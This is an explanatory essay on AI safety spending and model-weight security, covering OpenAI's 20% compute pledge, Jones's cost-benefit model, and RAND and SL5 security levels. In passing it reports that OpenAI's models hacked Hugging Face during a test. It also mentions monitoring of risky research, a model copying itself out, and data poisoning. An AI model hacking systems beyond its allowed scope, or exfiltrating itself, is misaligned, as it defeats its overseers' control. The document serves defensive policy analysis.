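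In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation that drew on internal documents. According to a summary in the newsletter Tech Brew, the team got about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware. Old chips do less work per hour than new ones, so a share counted in chips would overstate how much computing the researchers could do.

OpenAI says it has kept the promise. In July 2024, Senator Schatz's office (2024) published a letter from a group of US senators asking the company about its safety commitments. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the 20% promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, 2024). It added that it had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated this in a post, promising at least 20% to "safety efforts across the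 entire company" (reproduced in NDTV, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, 2024).

OpenAI is partly right, because it did say in the 2023 announcement that it expected "many teams to contribute". But it dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. By 2024, OpenAI had widened the purpose to safety in general. That would include a filter that stops today's chatbot from giving dangerous advice, which the 2023 wording probably would not.

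### A fifth of what?

Apart from the dispute over purpose, the pledge didn't specify how much compute OpenAI owed in a given year. "Secured to date" limits the promise to what the company had in July 2023, although many people thought it had promised a fifth of all the compute it would ever have. "Over the next four years" leaves open how the compute would be divided among those years. One of Kahn's sources said the team itself never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

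The difference is large because AI companies add chips so quickly. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its total tripled every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700. The tripling is an illustration, but a reasonable one, since Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year. A fifth of the original stock, spread evenly over four years, is 5 units a year, which falls from 5% of the total in the first year to about 0.2% in the fourth.

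| What OpenAI might have meant | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 1% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has that year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

*Each figure is a share of that year's total compute.*

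In the fourth year, the most generous interpretation gives safety 100 times as much compute as the first row. A team that received 1% to 2% during its first year still got well under half of what it was due under the first row's interpretation, but all of it under the third row's. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could also argue that it has missed no deadline.

OpenAI could have postponed most of the work without breaking the promise as worded, but that would have defeated much of its purpose, because OpenAI thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade and safety research is most useful before the systems it concerns exist. The team that was supposed to use the compute lasted less than a year of the four-year pledge.

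### What a checkable pledge would specify

The Seoul promise of "sufficient resources" lacks the details outsiders would need to check it. A checkable pledge would define the amount as either a stated quantity of chips or a percentage of each year's total compute. It would set a minimum for every year or quarter and measure compute in units that account for the age of the hardware. It would also say which work counts, who decides how to use the allocation, and what happens if the company falls short. Someone outside the company would need to see the records.

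Deciding which work counts as safety is probably the hardest part. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest research that adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). For every 100 units of compute used for research, monitoring uses another 20, or about 17% of the total. If OpenAI monitored everything this way and counted all the monitoring as safety, it would be most of the way to a fifth without doing any alignment research. Monitoring is valuable, and it may have been the best use of the chips after OpenAI's own models hacked the code-hosting company Hugging Face during a test that summer, but it is not what OpenAI promised in 2023.

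Anthropic's safety share also depends on which compute is counted. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That total excludes the chips that serve customers, so safety's share of all the company's compute must be lower. A single week may also be unrepresentative, since one large training run could change the percentage a good deal. Even so, the figure has a defined base and period, so Anthropic could publish it every quarter and let outsiders follow the trend.

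Some newer proposals tie the share of compute spent on safety to a trigger, as if-then commitments do. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes that companies devote 25% of their compute to safety by the time a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The strongest public model that it mentions scored 169. ptd bases the 25% on nuclear plants, where ptd finds that safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs. Anyone can check the trigger by looking up the score, but checking the share would depend on what companies disclose.

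### What companies and governments spend

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024), the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors made the best-known proposal for how much spending would be adequate. They called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The figure reflects a judgement that safety deserves effort on a scale comparable to making AI more capable, and was not derived from an estimate of costs and benefits. If compute is a fair guide to budgets, Anthropic would have to multiply its July share by more than five to reach a third.

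It is hard to say whether other companies come closer, because they publish so little. The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), asking roughly how many of their technical staff work mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had more than ten people, working on the immediate safety of its products. Olson (2026) made her own rough estimate in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, and suggested that everyone focused on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight".

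Outsiders also try to infer how much effort companies put into safety from what they publish. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, another LessWrong post, uses a language model to classify the companies' research as safety or non-safety by title. The post warns against directly comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic, because listing a paper in an index is not the same as featuring a post on a company's website. Publications are also a poor guide to spending, since companies have commercial reasons to publish their safety work and keep their other discoveries secret.

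The largest pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the foundation had made an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing disease and "technical solutions to AI resilience". In March 2026, the foundation promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within 12 months. In its answer to the institute, OpenAI described resilience as a core focus but did not say how much of either sum would go to it.

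Governments spend much less. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. Congress gave its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion, or 30,000 times that amount.

### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones arrived at that 1% figure when he tried to calculate the right amount to spend. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans in effect spent nearly 4% of GDP to limit that risk, through lost economic activity. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least as high. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown that 4% was the right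 amount.

American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This figure measures what people would pay to reduce small risks, not the price of a particular person's life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year, if the spending removes the whole risk.

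Jones's model allows for spending that removes only part of it. A typical person divides their income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period, which Jones sets at ten years, there is a single chance that everyone dies, and more spending makes this less likely. The best amount is the one at which another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as the consumption it replaces. Jones writes this condition as

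s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income that goes to safety, δ is the risk, and V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured against their consumption. The term η is the elasticity of the risk, or the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%.

To get numbers, Jones assumes that the risk falls along a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, x is the amount spent, and α determines how quickly spending reduces the risk. The first term is the risk that no amount of spending can remove. The second shrinks as spending rises, quickly at first and then more slowly. In Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. The baseline also assumes that a life is worth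 $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

The table gives Jones's results for the baseline and for changes to one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
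| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random, with the initial risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those that combined a low risk with ineffective spending. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations with a best amount of zero fell to 13%.

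### A problem with the units

One can check results like these with a simpler calculation. If GDP is $90,000 per person, 1% of it is $900. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, spending $900 per person is worthwhile when it cuts each person's risk of death by at least 900 in 10 million, or about 1 in 11,000.

Jones's baseline does not pass this test. If spending a whole year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, spending the first 1% lowers it by about 0.0035 percentage points, or 1 in 29,000. That reduction is worth about $345 and costs $900. Yet the model's recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade.

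The March 2025 version of the paper appears to mix up years and decades. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, more than two and a half times the most that spending could achieve. The mismatch seems to arise because the model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods. This makes safety look ten times as good a bargain as it should.

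If both are in years, the best spending is zero in the baseline and in every other row of the table except the last, where counting one future generation still justifies about 5% of GDP a year. The 15.8% figure then applies to a risk of 10% instead of 1%, and the 8.3% figure to a risk of 5%. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of roughly 2.5%.

The case for spending on this scale is therefore weaker than it looks, but it still holds under some assumptions. In a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk is that high and the danger will come within about a decade, spending 8% to 16% of GDP is still justified under Jones's assumptions. At a risk of 1%, spending that much is justified only if future people count or the money reduces the risk more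 than Jones assumes. In the abstract of a chapter later published in a University of Chicago Press book, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios, without counting future generations.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, the philosophers Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reach a similar conclusion about government spending. They argue that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters for the sake of current citizens. They avoid the argument from the vast number of people who might live in the future because, they say, it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and a democratic government can't adopt such a policy.

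### Whether money reduces the risk

All of these calculations depend on an estimate of what the spending achieves, which nobody has measured. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. There are good reasons to doubt that money helps much. The number of people who can do useful alignment research is limited, and a sudden, large increase in funding might mostly raise their salaries. Some research needs time or new ideas more than it needs chips. Techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product, so safety spending can speed up the AI race.

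The Superalignment team is some evidence on the other side. It had about 25 people and an agenda but lacked the chips to run some of its experiments, so at OpenAI in 2024 more compute would at least have allowed more research. The team did not last long enough to help show whether that research would have made a catastrophe less likely.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its compute between making models more capable, researching safety and serving customers. A regulator tries to keep the total danger as low as possible, while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. Extra compute for safety research has the same direct benefit for safety whether it is taken from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research also gives safety researchers more time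 before each new capability arrives, but it leaves the world exposed for longer at each stage and delays the benefits.

In Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. Also slowing capability research lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point, even under the best such rule Gan tested. These results depend on the assumptions that compute produces safety knowledge and that this knowledge reduces the danger.

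Gan's comparison of rules is more useful because it holds under a range of assumptions about how well safety research works. A company loses little by committing a fixed share of its compute to safety research before it knows how productive that research will be, unless the research also advances capabilities. This supports fixed pledges like the one OpenAI made in 2023. But Gan's best plans use the compute early, while OpenAI's loosely worded pledge allowed it to leave most of the compute until the last year.

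The doubt about effectiveness also matters much less at the level governments spend now. At $10 million per statistical life, the whole budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is worthwhile if it saves one expected American life a year. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country, this requires cutting the probability by about 1 in 340 million. It is hard to believe that a competent group of government testers achieves less than that. The first few million dollars usually pay for the most obviously useful work, which also helps show whether the next billion would be well spent. Someone who doubts Jones's 15.8% can therefore still support multiplying the centre's budget several times.

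### Whether the probabilities are good enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the other main input, the probability of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can get a credible probability from past cases or from a well-tested theory. An insurer knows how often houses burn down, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI, and there is no accepted theory of how it would happen. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, which they think looks more rigorous than it is when stated as a percentage.

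A forecaster's good record on other questions does not solve this problem, because forecasts of tiny probabilities are almost impossible to score. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.01% chance. Probably none of the disasters will happen, and both forecasters will look right even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can reasonably be expected to accept, and that a contested guess about extinction does not qualify.

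In Jones's model, a bad estimate of the risk could lead to spending far too much or far too little. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. Even if the whole risk fell within the next decade, the best level of spending, with the units corrected, would be nearly 3% of GDP a year under the experts' estimate and zero under the superforecasters'. Months of discussion during the tournament did little to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates. Jones's simulations don't remove the difficulty, because their range of 0% to 2% for the risk is itself a judgement. When he raised the top of the range to 10%, the average best spending more than doubled.

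This seems a sound objection to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the strength of a formula, but it doesn't mean that governments should leave the risk out of their budgets until someone can measure it. Any budget, whether $10 million or $300 billion, reflects a judgement about the danger, even if no official states a probability. Officials can ask how large the risk would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost, and then whether anyone can confidently say that the risk is smaller. Testing frontier models is worth its cost if the risk is 3%, 0.38% or far lower. Only people who share the experts' view would reach the same conclusion about a programme costing 3% of GDP. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies whose value does not depend on the estimate, and the British government already tests some of its emergency capabilities without assigning a probability to each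 disaster.

Their political argument applies mainly to laws that restrict people. It has less force against a company's pledge, because OpenAI did not need public agreement on the probability of extinction before promising a fifth of its chips. It had already decided the danger was serious enough, and chose the figure itself.

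## Securing model weights against theft

Security is one of the more tangible uses of a safety budget, and much of the other spending depends on it. Refusals, filters, monitoring and customer bans work only while the model runs on servers the company controls. A thief who copies the weights can avoid all of these safeguards and isn't bound by any promise the company has made to pause.

Someone who steals a model also avoids most of the cost of developing it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating about 750 words with a finished model cost less than half a cent. Models from Meta and the French company Mistral had leaked by early 2024. Neither leak caused a catastrophe, but a leak of today's best models could do far more damage.

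### Levels defined by the attacker

Sella Nevo and five co-authors wrote the RAND report after interviewing 32 experts, including national security officials and senior security staff at AI companies. They identified 38 kinds of attack. Fifteen are ordinary digital break-ins that use software flaws, stolen credentials or badly configured systems. The others include tampering with equipment, eavesdropping, bribery, extortion and armed raids. Strong defenses against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defenses against another, since even an excellent firewall can't stop a foreign agency from blackmailing an employee. The experts judged eight of the 38 to be probably beyond criminals but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them.

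RAND defines each of its five security levels by the attackers that a company at that level could probably stop, and suggests a minimum set of measures for each. Every level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls, multifactor login, staff training |
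| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Restricted access through software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, specialised hardware for every outside connection |
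| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers |

A company at SL2 does not plan for insiders. At SL3, it assumes that the attacker may already be an employee or have an employee's laptop, so it lets fewer people access the weights, and in fewer ways. The move to SL4 is larger. Leading state hackers may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, so the company builds its most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software. It also vets its investors and lets its security team refuse compromises that other departments want. At SL5, the protection should match what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets. RAND concluded in 2024 that this was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national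 security agencies.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting past each layer, the chance of getting past all of them would be 1 in 4 at SL3, 1 in 16 at SL4 and 1 in 256 at SL5. This calculation holds only if the layers are independent. A corrupt administrator with access to several layers could make eight layers little more secure than one, which helps explain why RAND asks for so many restrictions on staff at the higher levels.

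RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. These disagreements are hard to settle with evidence, because states rarely reveal their best operations and victims may take years to notice them. The levels are useful as a common scale, but a company that has adopted every SL4 measure can't be sure it would stop an SL4 attacker.

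### Where companies stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

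The rating is still plausible. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, also describes frontier companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3. As the Future of Life Institute (2025) noted, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard clearly defines which attackers it covers. Since May 2025 the standard has excluded sophisticated insiders, although SL3 is supposed to protect against insiders. Anthropic also said in its August risk report that its safeguards do not cover states that use previously unknown flaws. It added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers yet and that it was investing heavily in becoming able to do so.

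Anthropic recommends roughly security level 4 (SL4) for any developer whose models have automated AI research, and it told investors in November that its own models had done so. If the Financial Times is right, Anthropic's security is at least one level below what it recommends.

Recent incidents don't inspire much confidence either. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme (Rao (2026), *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*), so OpenAI could learn from the result. People can use a model without holding its weights, and breaking into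 a company's systems is only a step towards stealing them.

Still, the Hacktron case suggests that a company can fall to a lower security level, such as from SL3 to SL2, without changing its defenses. RAND defines the levels by what attackers can do, and AI is making small teams of attackers more capable.

Companies' written policies don't always promise even SL3. METR lists weight security among the common elements of the twelve policies it compared, but the level of protection varies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the think tank Institute for Progress, Nevo points out that version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind has since issued version 3.0. Nevo also found that OpenAI's policy set no concrete security benchmark for comparable dangers.

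### Making the weights slow to copy

Frontier models are very large, which gives defenders a natural advantage. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers and pass it on, as an engineer could with a good research idea. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report for which the think tank IAPS consulted 21 security experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible" for this reason.

Because model weights are so large, a company can slow their theft by limiting how fast any data can leave the place where it keeps them. At one megabyte a second, a full copy of a one-terabyte model would take about 12 days to leave. At ten kilobytes a second, it would take a little over three years. By then the model would probably be out of date, and the defenders would have had all that time to notice the theft.

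The difference between the two speeds matters because skilled intruders are patient. RAND reports that most state-sponsored hacking groups go undiscovered for years, so an intruder could easily stay hidden for 12 days, though three years would be much harder. The limit also has to apply to the whole secure area, because a hundred connections that each carry ten kilobytes a second would bring the time back down to 12 days. It has to be part of the hardware too, or an intruder who took over the software could remove it.

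A limit of ten kilobytes a second lets through roughly 1,700 English words each second, enough for about 400 people reading at normal speed. That might suit researchers who mostly exchange text with a model, but it would be far too low for a public chatbot and awkward for engineers who regularly move large files. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. They may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind.

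A limit on network transfers does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive, so it works only alongside guards, searches and control over who enters the building.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to specify how a company could meet RAND's highest security level. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft dated March. Contributors include senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

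The draft covers only the requirements that take years to arrange. It leaves out measures such as password policies, which a company can change in a week, but a company can't quickly add shielding to the walls of a finished data centre. Chips require even earlier planning because manufacturers have to include security features before they complete the design, so a company that wants more secure chips in 2029 needs to be talking to manufacturers now. Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in current products. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection for a model in memory depends on a separate processor, and manufacturers generally don't try to defend chips against physical attacks.

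The design centres on network controls. The company does its research on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, it keeps the weights in smaller "weight enclaves", where only tested and digitally signed code may run and where hardware limits the flow of data out. Researchers can write and run code freely only on the wider isolated network, where AI systems can also run experiments in confined environments. Each enclave has to fit within one building, and anything too large for the outgoing limit travels on encrypted drives. This could rule out training one model across several sites, which companies might want to do. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with a daily delivery of drives, but they call this speculative.

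The physical controls follow the rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold secrets. The rooms have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding keeps electronic signals from leaking out, and interlocking doors prevent one person from following another inside. The draft also calls for chips that protect a model even if an attacker has taken over the rest of the computer.

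Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a detailed background form, and the company screens people again every 13 to 18 months. It also interviews those at the two highest levels and their references. Critical operations on the weights require two authorised people. The last group of controls covers suppliers, including suppliers of data, because an attacker could plant material in the data to corrupt a model trained on it. Companies would have to hold and screen all outside data before using it, but nobody yet knows how to reliably detect material hidden by a skilled attacker.

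These controls would make it very hard to offer a model to the public, but the draft is mainly for a company that is close to automating AI research. Such a company would get much of a model's value from internal use, so it could tolerate an isolated network better than a chatbot business could. Isolating the network avoids part of the problem RAND identified in 2024, when it judged that companies could not use the products then available to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

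The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, but it isn't asking them to operate at SL5 all the time. Suppose that a secure site takes three years to build and the switch takes another six months. A company that decides at the start of 2029 that it needs SL5 will have it by the middle of that year if its site is already built, or by the middle of 2032 if it only starts building then. However, a company that builds early pays for an option it might never use.

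The schedule for SL5 already looks late. The Institute for Security and Technology, the Task Force's parent organisation, warned on its web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that SL5 would probably not arrive before automated AI research unless something changed. Anthropic's declaration in November came at least a year before the Task Force's target. If Anthropic had to reach SL5 today, it could start from a small prototype of an isolated network.

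Thiergart and colleagues also leave some important questions open in the draft. They doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's spies without government help, and they don't know whether anyone can adequately protect long-distance links between sites. They leave safeguards designed for a misaligned model to later versions, although they expect many of the draft's measures to help stop a model from copying itself out.

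### A secure building for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (4 August 2026) describes a purpose-built site for inference, which means running a trained model to get answers. People can use a model there but not develop it. Running a model is simpler than training one, and RAND thinks companies could do it at SL5 with existing technology.

The design divides the site into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Designers keep each component as simple as possible and use mathematical proofs to check the critical ones. This is easier for a component that does only one job than for a general-purpose server, which has a vast amount of software that might contain a flaw.

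The site's security makes it less flexible, since its connections are limited, its software is fixed and few people may enter. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for ordinary commercial use. An intelligence agency could use such a site for a model that analyses secret documents. A company could also move a model there if it discovered after training that the model was too dangerous to keep anywhere else.

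RAND's claim that such sites "can be implemented today" is consistent with its pessimism in 2024, because the earlier report covered the whole life of a model, including training, research and public use. The new design protects only a finished model, so a thief could still steal the model during training. RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as next steps, so the claim still needs testing in a real building.

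### Public standards and public money

Nevo gives two good reasons to expect companies to spend too little on securing model weights by themselves. If a foreign state steals a model or plants a hidden flaw in it to exploit in a war, most of the harm falls on people other than the company's shareholders. And a company that slows its research to improve security may lose ground to rivals that don't. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to" (Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Laws in California and the European Union already impose some security duties.

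A requirement to secure model weights needs a standard, and the American government has only begun to write one. In July, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets technical standards. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and looks for gaps. According to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft recommends layered protection, encryption, monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and sometimes complete isolation from other networks. The public could comment on the draft until 25 September.

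The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. The SL5 Task Force wants to start on most of these first because they take longest. A company that followed the NIST draft alone might improve its software while building another data centre with inadequate physical security. That would be an expensive mistake. IAPS reports that American companies plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres, and argues that security is cheaper, and sometimes only possible, at the design stage.

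NIST seems to be considering the wider problem. A workshop agenda (NIST, 2026) lists talks on the SL5 Standard, a separate RAND standard for SL3, and the government's framework for AI data centres. An SL3 standard is less ambitious than an SL5 one, but it may do more good in the next year or two if the leading companies have not fully reached SL3. IAPS also recommends working in stages, starting with current best practice.

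Nevo's proposal goes much further than a standard, calling for a national effort over two to three years, led from the White House, to enable the United States to protect AI systems at SL5. The defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove that the new version works as intended. Other agencies would share technology that protects hardware from tampering, help companies screen staff and map the suppliers of critical parts. Every three months, a government team would attack important AI systems using the methods of a hostile state, and the companies would have to fix the weaknesses it found.

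The defence or energy department would begin with small pilot sites that run finished models. If the pilots worked, the government would build and own full-scale SL5 data centres, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as they do the national laboratories. Nevo estimates that this last stage would cost tens of billions of dollars.

A $30 billion programme to secure model weights would cost thousands of times the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which gets at most $10 million, but only a fraction of what the industry plans to spend on data centres. At the usual value of $10 million per statistical life, the programme would be worth its cost if it saved 3,000 lives in expectation, for example by cutting the chance of a catastrophe that kills 3 million people by 0.1 percentage points. Someone who thinks the theft of a model could plausibly lead to such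 a catastrophe may find that a reasonable price. The pilots are easier to justify, because they cost much less and would show whether the rest of the programme is feasible.

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that AI companies would benefit from classified assessments of the threats against them. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and elsewhere what mattered most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, ahead of every technical measure. The ranking makes sense if no technical defence can reliably stop a leading state, since the remaining option is to threaten it with consequences for trying. Several co-authors disclose that they work for a company that sells security testing, and some of the paper's other recommendations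 would increase demand for such testing.

### The cost in speed

Rosen also said that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow the development of AI, which is probably the main reason companies have not already done it. Among the measures for SL4 and SL5, RAND's experts disagreed most about those that would hurt productivity and collaboration, and their estimates of the damage varied greatly. Anthropic has published no figure from its prototype, so outsiders still have little evidence of how large the losses would be.

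The slowdown from tighter security may be tolerable if all companies accept it. If every American developer slows by a tenth, none falls behind the others, though all lose ground to foreign competitors. But a stolen model could give those competitors far more than a tenth of a year's progress, so a country can also lose its lead through lax security. People who want AI to develop more slowly may see the delay as a benefit.

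Nevo and the Task Force try to postpone the choice by asking companies and governments to build the capacity for SL5 without using it yet. This delays most of the loss of productivity, but a company will face the choice again when it must decide whether to switch to SL5. That will likely be when a new model is unusually powerful, which is also when the company will seem to have the most to lose by slowing down.

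### What leaks without the weights

A company that secures its weights can still lose the knowledge it used to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends the RAND scale to research ideas and identifies 44 ways to obtain them. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole two years' worth of ideas would need only about one-eighth as much computing power to reach the same performance.

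Ideas are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Limiting outgoing data doesn't protect a secret that fits in a sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up knowledge so that few people know the whole of an important method. They add that at the two highest levels, a company might also have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication, and they expect protecting ideas to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does.

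Weight security is most useful against groups that could not have trained the model themselves. A terrorist group that learned a better training method would still need thousands of chips to use it, whereas stolen weights would give it a finished model. For a state with its own data centres and researchers, the ideas behind a model may be almost as valuable as the weights. Protecting weights alone is therefore less useful against a rival state, and the ideas need protection too.

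A rival can also learn from a model through distillation, which means collecting large numbers of the model's answers and training its own model on them. American security agencies warned in September that Chinese companies were doing this systematically to US frontier models (Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The copy may be worse than the original, but making it doesn't require breaking into a data centre. A company that sells access to its model can limit customers' use and monitor it for suspicious patterns, but it can't do either very strictly without losing business.

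Perhaps the most awkward objection to securing weights is that some developers give theirs away. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are mostly Chinese and only months behind the best closed ones. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), researchers say these models are helping China close the gap with the United States. If an open model will have the same dangerous ability as a closed one in eight months, even perfect security for the closed model keeps that ability from criminals only until then.

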